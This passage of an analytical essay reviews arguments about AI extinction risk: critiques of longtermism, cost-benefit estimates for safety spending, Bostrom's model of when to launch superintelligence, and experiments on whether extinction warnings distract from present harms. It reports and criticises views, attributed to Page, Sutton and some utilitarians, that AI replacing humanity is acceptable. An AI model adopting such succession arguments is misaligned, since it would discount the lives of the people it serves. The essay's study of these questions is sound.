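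Cremer and Kemp cite some figures on how unusual the outlook is. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Neither survey measured what the world's population thinks about the distant future, which Cremer and Kemp say researchers still need to find out. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that a small group should not rely on one contested theory when it advises governments on risks that everybody faces.

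The field's funding strengthens the concern. They calculate that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it was for existential risk. Musk, Tallinn and Buterin had helped start or fund other parts of the field. In their 2024 version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk.

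The response to the paper gave its argument some support. In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish. Some of the disagreement was about whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is one side's account, and it describes a fear of losing funding, not an actual loss. But if critics have to worry about their funding, a field will get less criticism than it needs.

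Some effective altruists openly prefer expert judgement. *Technocracy vs populism*, a reply on their forum, treats the dispute as a choice between the two and argues that more populist decisions produce worse results on average. Experts are probably better at estimating whether a virus could escape from a laboratory, but they have no similar advantage in deciding whether humanity ought to become posthuman, or how much present comfort to give up for people a million years from now. Cremer and Kemp's main proposal is consistent with this distinction. They want scholars to study how humanity could die out separately from the ethics of how much that would matter, and they want the public to have a say in the policies that follow.

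This charge holds up better than the others. It also leaves the extinction frame largely intact, since hardly anyone needs a special moral theory to oppose the death of everyone. But the further idea that humanity must fill the galaxy or count as a failure lacks public support. In *Against longtermism*, Torres suggests slowing down or completely halting technological innovation, which very few voters have asked for either. Brennan responds by asking what would happen to premature babies who depend on ventilators.

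### Extinction for the sake of happy AIs

In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, made a related charge from inside the AI safety field. In *Suicidal Compassion*, he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it (Hendrycks, 2026). He is also concerned about accelerationists, but less so.

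Under total utilitarianism, only the sum of well-being matters, so it makes no difference whether a human or a machine enjoys it. The eight billion people now alive are a tiny fraction of the number of simulated minds that Bostrom imagined. A strict total utilitarian who believed those minds would be conscious and happy could accept human extinction in return for a very small increase in the chance that they come to exist. Under Bostrom's definition, such a person would not have to call the result an existential catastrophe.

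But the same theory also supports Bostrom's reason for putting safety before speed. An AI system that killed everyone might turn out to feel nothing, or to suffer, and the vast future value that utilitarians hope for would be lost. A patient utilitarian would therefore wait to find out what such a system would feel. The danger Hendrycks describes is greatest when utilitarians are in a hurry, for instance because they expect a less scrupulous company to build such a system first.

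Some prominent people in AI have said they would accept the end of humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution", which fits what Musk said in court about their quarrel. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward and a former senior scientist at DeepMind, said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and regard this as natural.

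Page and Sutton, however, appeal to evolution, not to the total quantity of happiness. Their remarks show that the attitude exists near the top of the field, but they are weak evidence about utilitarians and do not show how many employees of AI companies would trade human survival for anything. An anonymous survey of staff would be more informative than more quotations from famous people.

Torres had warned for years about people who favour replacing humanity, and Hendrycks shares the concern. Both think that a moral theory centred on the quantity of future value can leave human beings out. Torres traces the wish to replace humanity to the same hope of a posthuman future that inspired much of AI safety, and so sees the people issuing extinction warnings as part of the problem. Hendrycks instead blames utilitarians and accelerationists, and still treats human extinction as the thing to prevent.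 *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had already criticised accelerationists. Hendrycks is one of the leading organisers of extinction warnings, so his attack on utilitarianism counts against the idea of a single worldview. It also shows that Torres was right to ask whose survival the warnings were meant to protect.

Effective altruists received Hendrycks more warmly than they had Torres. The opening post of the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* calls the article excellent and well-informed, and urges the movement to prepare an answer. One commenter in the thread complains that Hendrycks essentially assumes impartial utilitarianism must be wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and adds that slave owners would have disliked them too.

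Another objection in the thread concerns "eigenism", the moral view Hendrycks favours instead, which holds that we owe more to those more closely connected to us. The commenter asks whether this also justifies favouring one's own sex, race or nation. This is a serious question for any morality based on closeness. But people can refuse to be replaced without adopting eigenism, by holding only that a company has no right to risk the lives of eight billion people without their consent, however happy its machines might be.

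## A cost-benefit case that counts only people alive today

Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on slightly improving the odds. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) argues that the United States should spend far more than it does, and that the case for this spending doesn't require longtermism. Neither author is hostile to longtermism. Carl Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where Greaves and MacAskill had published their case for strong longtermism.

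Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using the future-generations argument to guide governments. Many voters reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if later generations never existed. The argument also "overshoots", because anyone who accepts the premise should also accept extreme sacrifices from the living for minuscule reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley argue instead that preventing a catastrophe is worth a great deal because of the people alive today whom it would kill.

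### The calculation for the United States

American agencies already put a dollar value on safety when they write rules about roads or pollution. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure and $7 million as its lowest.

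Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that kill at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

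They propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that reduction follows in five steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
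2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, the highest official discount rate, 7% a year, reduces it to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

The programme's benefits therefore exceed its cost even if we assign no value to the lives of foreigners and future Americans. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

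The assumed reduction in risk is the weakest input. They defend it by imagining a vast number of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is a modest claim, but their most cautious calculation leaves little room for error. If the programme lowered the risk by only 0.07 percentage points, the benefit to living Americans would be about $360 billion, less than the maximum cost.

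AI also accounts for very little of the programme. About $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for pandemics, and they argue that this part would be worth the money even if it only prevented outbreaks as bad as COVID-19. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion, which by their figures is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 50,000. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove only a five-hundredth of that risk. If the risk were one in 10,000, the spending would have to remove about a fifth of it, which is much harder to believe. The argument therefore depends on the risk not being tiny, even though it doesn't rely on counting future generations.

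In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a much larger figure for AI alone. He begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones's main scenario assumes a 1% risk of extinction over a decade and that spending could remove half of that risk, which justifies spending 15.8% of GDP. In most scenarios, the best level of spending is at least 1% of GDP a year, without counting future generations.

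That 1% would be more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school. Across ten million simulations, the best amount averaged slightly above 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of them because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked. Jones had to guess how much spending would reduce the risk. The main scenario assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and nobody has data to check this. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion is much smaller because they priced work that people could start now, whereas Jones asked how much would be worth spending if more money kept reducing the risk.

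### Eight million lives or ten trillion

Gowers applied the same reasoning to the whole world in October 2026. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal, given up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and invited Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers was still unsure how worried to be, but accepted because the stakes were so high. He calculated that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. He also wonders whether he could face his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson if he came to believe the risk was 30% and did little about it.

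If we use the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation instead, the same reduction saves 10¹³ lives, or ten trillion. This is over a million times as many, but the difference affects a decision only if the smaller number is too small to justify the cost. Three invented policies show when that happens:

| Policy | Cost per life saved, counting 8.2 billion living people | Cost per life saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people |
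| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 points for $400 billion | $49,000 | 4 cents |
| Lower it by one in a billion for $1 billion | $122 million | $100 |
| Build a $10 billion refuge for 10,000 people, with a 0.1% chance that they alone survive and rebuild | $1 billion | A tenth of a cent |

A government that values a life at $7 million should pay for the first policy whether or not it counts future people, but for the other two only if it does. Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist good" because refuges would save hardly anyone alive today but could allow humanity to recover.

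Both counts favour AI safety research, safer laboratories and early detection of new diseases. Only the count that includes future people could justify the more extreme measures Shulman and Thornley describe, such as paying researchers to leave any field that adds even slightly to the danger, or cutting pensions and medical care to fund prevention. They think a democratic government that tried this would lose most of its support. A longtermist could also reject such measures on the ground that there are limits to what a state may demand of its citizens. The two counts can also rank the same dangers differently. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, so preventing it ranks higher when only living people are counted.

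Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. They argue that the two policies largely share the same priorities, because the most promising measures against existential risk, such as AI safety research, already pass a cost-benefit test. They add that safety measures reduce each other's benefit, so further spending achieves less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped virus destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of escape would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. Better detection that halves the chance that an escaped virus destroys civilisation would cut it by the same amount on its own, but by only a quarter of a point if the research were already safer.

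This argument is convincing for viruses, where several cheap measures are available. It is less convincing for AI, because many campaigners most want a long halt to development. The programme does not include such a halt, which could do great harm to people alive today by delaying medicine and growth.

Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists who want governments to do more than cost-benefit analysis would justify try to persuade citizens to support it. If longtermists convinced Americans to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay for, partly out of respect for them and partly because people may otherwise fear what longtermists would do with power.

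The current-people argument also gives extinction itself less importance. If only living people count, the death of all 8.2 billion is about 1.6 times as bad as the death of five billion. The enormous difference Parfit saw between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone almost disappears. The argument therefore supports warnings about AI catastrophes in general, with extinction as the worst, but gives no special reason to talk about extinction rather than billions of deaths.

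### Alexander and MacAskill on what to tell the public

Scott Alexander had drawn a practical lesson from the same idea in 2022, when effective altruists were increasingly presenting their work as longtermism. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022) cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of AI able to transform society by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 might therefore still be alive when it arrives, and could be killed by it. Alexander thought it strange to start by asking people whether they cared about their descendants in the year 30,000 when one could tell them that "you and everyone you know might die".

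He recommended "existential risk" as the public message because listeners would not have to accept a controversial philosophy or feel asked to neglect people who are suffering now, and could concentrate on whether the danger is real. He also said that philosophers motivated by longtermism should say so openly.

Alexander also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the next century rarely disagree about what to do. By his estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best charities could save for $30 million. He doubted that longtermists were asking for that much money for such small reductions in risk. But at that rate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $30 billion to a donor who counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's programme could cost more than ten times as much for that reduction,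 so such a donor should give to the best charities instead, unless the programme works much better than Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimate. Alexander's claim is more plausible for a rich government, which already pays millions of dollars to save one of its own citizens, than for the donors he was addressing.

MacAskill replied under the post, shortly before publishing *What We Owe the Future*, his book defending longtermism. He wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on, and he doubted that fear of AI would be easier to promote. In tests by the research group Rethink Priorities, educated members of the public had reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. They preferred the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" to "existential risk", and AI came last among about ten dangers they thought the government should prepare for. MacAskill admitted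 that this last result is weak evidence of how well a message on AI would work.

He also argued that a movement should promote its goals and not just the means to them. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which is worse for animals. Similarly, people who joined only because they feared extinction might lose interest if AI progress slowed. They might also neglect futures in which humans survive but AI locks in bad values, a danger MacAskill gave a lot of weight to.

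MacAskill's other warning has proved more important, since AI progress has not slowed. He feared that people who did not care about the distant future would realise how much they could personally gain from AI, judge the danger small by comparison and become accelerationists. This is a good reason not to treat the two messages as interchangeable, but a weaker reason to prefer longtermist arguments in public, because most listeners would not pay attention until they heard about a danger within their own lifetimes.

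### When the living might gain from taking the risk

Nick Bostrom developed MacAskill's worry into a formal argument. In 2003 he had briefly considered how long people would wait for new technology if they cared only about those already alive. Bostrom (2026) returns to this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and stop them from ageing. To those who say that building it will kill everyone, Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

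In a simplified example, a person has 40 years left to live and would gain another 1,000 if superintelligence went well. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. If *p* is the probability of the bad outcome, going ahead gives the person an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,040 years of life. This is more than the 40 years they would otherwise have whenever *p* is below 1 − 40/1,040, or about 96%.

Bostrom's own figures are similar. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live about 1,400 years on average, and the break-even risk would be 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, going ahead would increase life expectancy as long as the risk was below a third. Hendrycks worries about utilitarians who would risk humanity for the sake of happy machines, but this calculation allows the same risk for the benefit of human beings.

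In a set of slides, the economist Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Jones calculates what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. If they are not very averse to risk, they should accept 33%. If they are more averse, they should accept 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. But if AI also halved death rates, even the cautious should accept about 25%. Jones also wants the United States to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety. This is compatible with finding that AI could be worth a considerable risk, because people who accept a risk for its benefits still have reason to reduce it.

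### Discounting, consent and the quality of a longer life

Bostrom says the 97% result comes from a very simple model, and he adds several complications. These matter a lot because the result depends on the assumption that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as the next year of life. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

If people discount later years at 3%, the 40 years they already expect are worth about 23 of today's years. A life of 1,040 years is worth only 33, because years after the first century or so count for very little. The break-even risk then falls from 96% to 30%. Quality of life also becomes important. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life today, the break-even risk would rise to 65%. If it were only half as good, perhaps because people had lost control over their own affairs, no risk would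 be worth taking. Bostrom assumes life would get better, which is reasonable if the technology does what people want, but a long life under an AI-backed dictatorship would also count as survival.

Under the discounted sum, the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how long a person has left to live. An 85-year-old with six years left should accept a risk of up to 84%, while a child with 70 years left should refuse anything above 12%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. But whoever launches a superintelligence also makes the choice for others, including the child, whereas a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life.

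Olle Häggström's main objection concerns consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. He also expects that most people would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom was asking what would benefit people, not who should decide, as he points out in the comments under the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. He adds that the decision will probably not be made in the most legitimate way. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it makes the issue of consent more urgent.

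Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies, which reveals another problem. By the toy sum, it would then be right to kill 95% of people for certain so that the rest could live for another 1,000 years. Almost everyone would call that an atrocity. A shared gamble is fairer, because everyone has the same chance of surviving, but the sum gives the same result for both. Adding up years of life is therefore not enough to justify a decision like this, even for someone who cares only about the living.

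The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects in the same discussion that the model leaves out living people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replies that he does discuss concern for children, and that concern for ageing parents roughly cancels it out. He leaves the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis.

The strength of that wish depends on how people are asked about it. In a study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people at first judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. This rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Many people seem to care about humanity's future once they think about it, so a calculation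 that leaves out that future does not fully represent the interests of people alive today.

Kulveit also predicted that people would remember the surgery metaphor and forget the qualifications. There is some support for this in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter issue by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026). It summarised the paper within days under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though the line below mentioned that a pause at the very end might make sense.

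### The option of waiting

The toy sum offers only two choices, to launch now or never. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom devotes most of the paper to how long humanity should do so. Each year of delay lets safety research lower the risk, but more people die in the meantime. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, his models recommend the following waits:

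| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, and later life is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, for people averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

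A high risk can justify a delay of about a decade even for people who care only about themselves. If research is very slow, the best delay is often shorter, because there is little to gain from waiting. If all years count equally and research achieves nothing, an immediate launch is the best choice in the model even at a risk of 95%.

The waits in the table are probably too short. To give people an average of 40 years left, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are young and far from death. Putting the actual rate into his formula, with all years counting equally, lengthens the wait at a 20% risk from eight months to about eleven years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, since the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, but it would still be years.

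Better medicine would further reduce the number of deaths from delaying superintelligence. Bostrom considers a world in which ordinary research is about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Humanity could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would bring today.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause for perhaps some months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. The plan's weakness is that it relies on companies and governments to stop when the rewards for continuing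 are greatest. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, which leaves them little time to pause alone.

Counting future generations affects how long a delay in AI is justified far more than it affects how much to spend on safety research. On Bostrom's figures from 2003, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who counts only people alive today has good reason to pay for AI safety, and probably to accept a pause of several years, but would want the technology in time to benefit from it. Campaigners who want to halt AI for several generations need another argument, such as the interests of people not yet born or the right of those now alive to refuse the risk.

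## The Zurich experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

A well-founded warning about extinction could still do damage if it led people to neglect the harm AI already does. Critics of the 2023 open letters repeatedly made this accusation, and defenders just as often denied it, but for months hardly anyone on either side offered evidence. Critics still make the accusation. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls talk of existential risk an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from people's personal data.

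The distraction claim is that present harms get less attention, money or regulation than they would if fewer people had warned about extinction. Comparing 2022 with 2024 cannot settle this, because interest in almost everything about AI grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even if interest in algorithmic bias had doubled, the claim would still be true if that interest would have tripled with fewer warnings. The claim also covers several kinds of distraction, any of which could happen without the others.

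| What is in short supply | What the claim predicts | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or job loss | Experiments on what people think after a warning |
| Media coverage | Stories about extinction take space from stories about present harms | Counts of articles by topic over time |
| Research money | Funders move money away from present harms | Grant records and public budgets |
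| Regulators' time | Officials and legislators leave present harms for later | Records of laws, hearings and staffing |

The best evidence concerns public concern, and it comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich.

### What people read and how they answered

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

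In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi based the headlines on real ones and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

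Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they judged how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that people were confusing how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. They asked all three questions in the third study.

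The extinction headlines did alarm people about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the third study showed a rise of 0.31, which could more easily be chance. The distraction claim predicts that ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. They changed as follows:

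| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
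| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Only one of the seven changes meets that threshold, and it is a rise.

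The fall of 0.42 points in the second study only just misses the cutoff, and it deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. If reading about extinction really made bias and job losses seem less important, that would be the effect critics feared. But the third study was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random, and there the rating rose slightly. Averaging the two results by number of participants leaves a fall of about 0.1 points out of ten. (The second study also included Britons and the third did not, so a real effect in Britain remains possible.)

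The third study did not detect a fall in perceived impact, but its reported figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, though not a much larger one. The experiments therefore do not rule out a slight distraction, but they make a big one unlikely, at least in the minutes after someone reads the news.

People also remained more worried about present harms than about extinction. In the third study, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to do so, even if they had just read five headlines about existential risk. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation. Part of the explanation may be the scale, because someone who rates the impact of misinformation at eight out of ten can rate extinction only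 two points higher. The greater worry about present harms thus comes from their higher probability, which hardly anyone disputes.

### What five headlines cannot show

Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw five headlines once, whereas critics of the extinction frame object to years of news coverage, conferences and lobbying. Repeated warnings could have a stronger effect, or people could get used to them and stop reacting.

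A more serious limit is that the control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines only added to what people had already seen that day. On a front page or in a minister's diary, an item about extinction takes the place of something else. The experiments test whether hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about bias, but people might also become less concerned because they hear about bias less often.

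Separate ratings also let a participant give nine out of ten to every danger on the list. Hoes and Gilardi had people rank the dangers as well, which forces a choice, and asked whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those answers would be closer to political action, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the separate ratings. The participants were also ordinary citizens, who are in a different position from a senator's aide who has to choose between two briefings.

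Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. Nobody seems to have published a replication since. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the tendency to treat AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise take the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and regard the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators as an open question.

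### The argument taken apart

A group of philosophers examined the claim without collecting new data. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild it from newspaper articles and blog posts as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves;
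- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians direct their legislation at future AI.

The second premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms if these effects occur. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they are not neutral in this dispute.

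Their treatment of causes is persuasive. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that well enough without extinction warnings. Governments listen to rich companies whatever the topic. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they usually played down the dangers.

The Zurich researchers are less convincing about how companies frame the debate. They point out that Google withdrew an image generator in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators. These cases show that companies worry about present scandals, but they are weak evidence of which risks executives prefer to discuss with ministers.

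Swoboda and colleagues infer that political leaders have kept paying attention to present harms. They cite Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. But legislators and campaigners can spend months on a bill before a governor vetoes it, and the critics' complaint is about that lost time.

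The second premise fails as a general rule, because attention to one danger can spread to others. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing for safety. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which is fair for the argument they reconstruct but doesn't show that the claim is false.

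### News coverage, searches and grants

Counts of news stories are mostly evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language news about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model extracted 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones.

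Such rankings depend on how researchers define the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, used a different scheme for six countries. It combined environmental and socioeconomic harms into one category, which ranked first. The researchers also found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. Politics evidently influences which dangers people read about, regardless of what extinction campaigners do.

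Coverage in Spanish newspapers gives the critics more support. For *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) studied six newspapers from December 2022 to November 2023, a period that includes both open letters and the Bletchley summit. Of 547 statements that named something at risk from AI, 27.7% concerned civilisation or humanity and 26.5% concerned individuals, while no other category reached 20%.

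García-Orosa and colleagues found these statements by searching for the word "risk", which journalists tend to use for things that might happen. A report on a worker already fired by an algorithm may not use the word, so the method probably exaggerates the share of speculative dangers. Even so, more than 70% of the statements were not about humanity's survival. The researchers suspect that some technology executives promote distant dangers to avoid regulation. The figures show how newspapers divided their attention, but not what they would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

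*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that after ChatGPT's release, journalists referred more often to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining which ones they meant. Readers could take these phrases to mean killer machines or faulty credit scores, and counting topics cannot capture that difference.

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from a late 2023 review of searches, grants and policy. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, but says so and reports some results that are awkward for that side. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all increased after the burst of extinction coverage that spring. The author then used a simple statistical model to allow for growing interest in AI generally. In that model, when searches about existential risk rose, searches for the Algorithmic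 Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, also rose, while searches for copyright fell moderately and those for AI ethics fell very slightly. The author admits that influences missing from the model could explain these patterns. The effects are also small and go in both directions, so they only weakly support either side.

Grants to the critics went up. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. It gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and later $1.1 million over two years. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on some of this money before the spring. Publicity from the quarrel over extinction may even have helped these organisations, since it made their leaders better known.

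Extinction warnings were never likely to distract private donors much from present harms, because different foundations fund the two kinds of work. If Open Philanthropy had spent less on AI safety, the money would probably have gone to pandemics or malaria, not to studies of biased hiring. The warnings could more easily shift government research budgets, since the same officials choose between the two. The closest thing to an example is the decision by Britain's AI Security Institute to drop bias from its priorities, but that came in 2025, after ministers had largely stopped talking about extinction.

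### Limited agendas

The critics' best answer came two years before the Zurich article. In the magazine Noema in July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three academics and a Google vice president, grant that those who call extinction a priority also want action on more immediate risks. But they argue that making extinction a global priority would necessarily draw attention and resources away from present harms, because "governments only pass a certain number of laws each year" and researchers have limited time. They would let research on extinction continue but not rank the risk alongside climate change and nuclear war.

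Research on climate change suggests that people can pay less attention to a threat without worrying less about it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the sudden arrival of COVID-19 to test whether people have a limited capacity for worry, so that a new fear pushes out an old one, and whether they have a limited capacity for attention. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that attention to threats may be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is.

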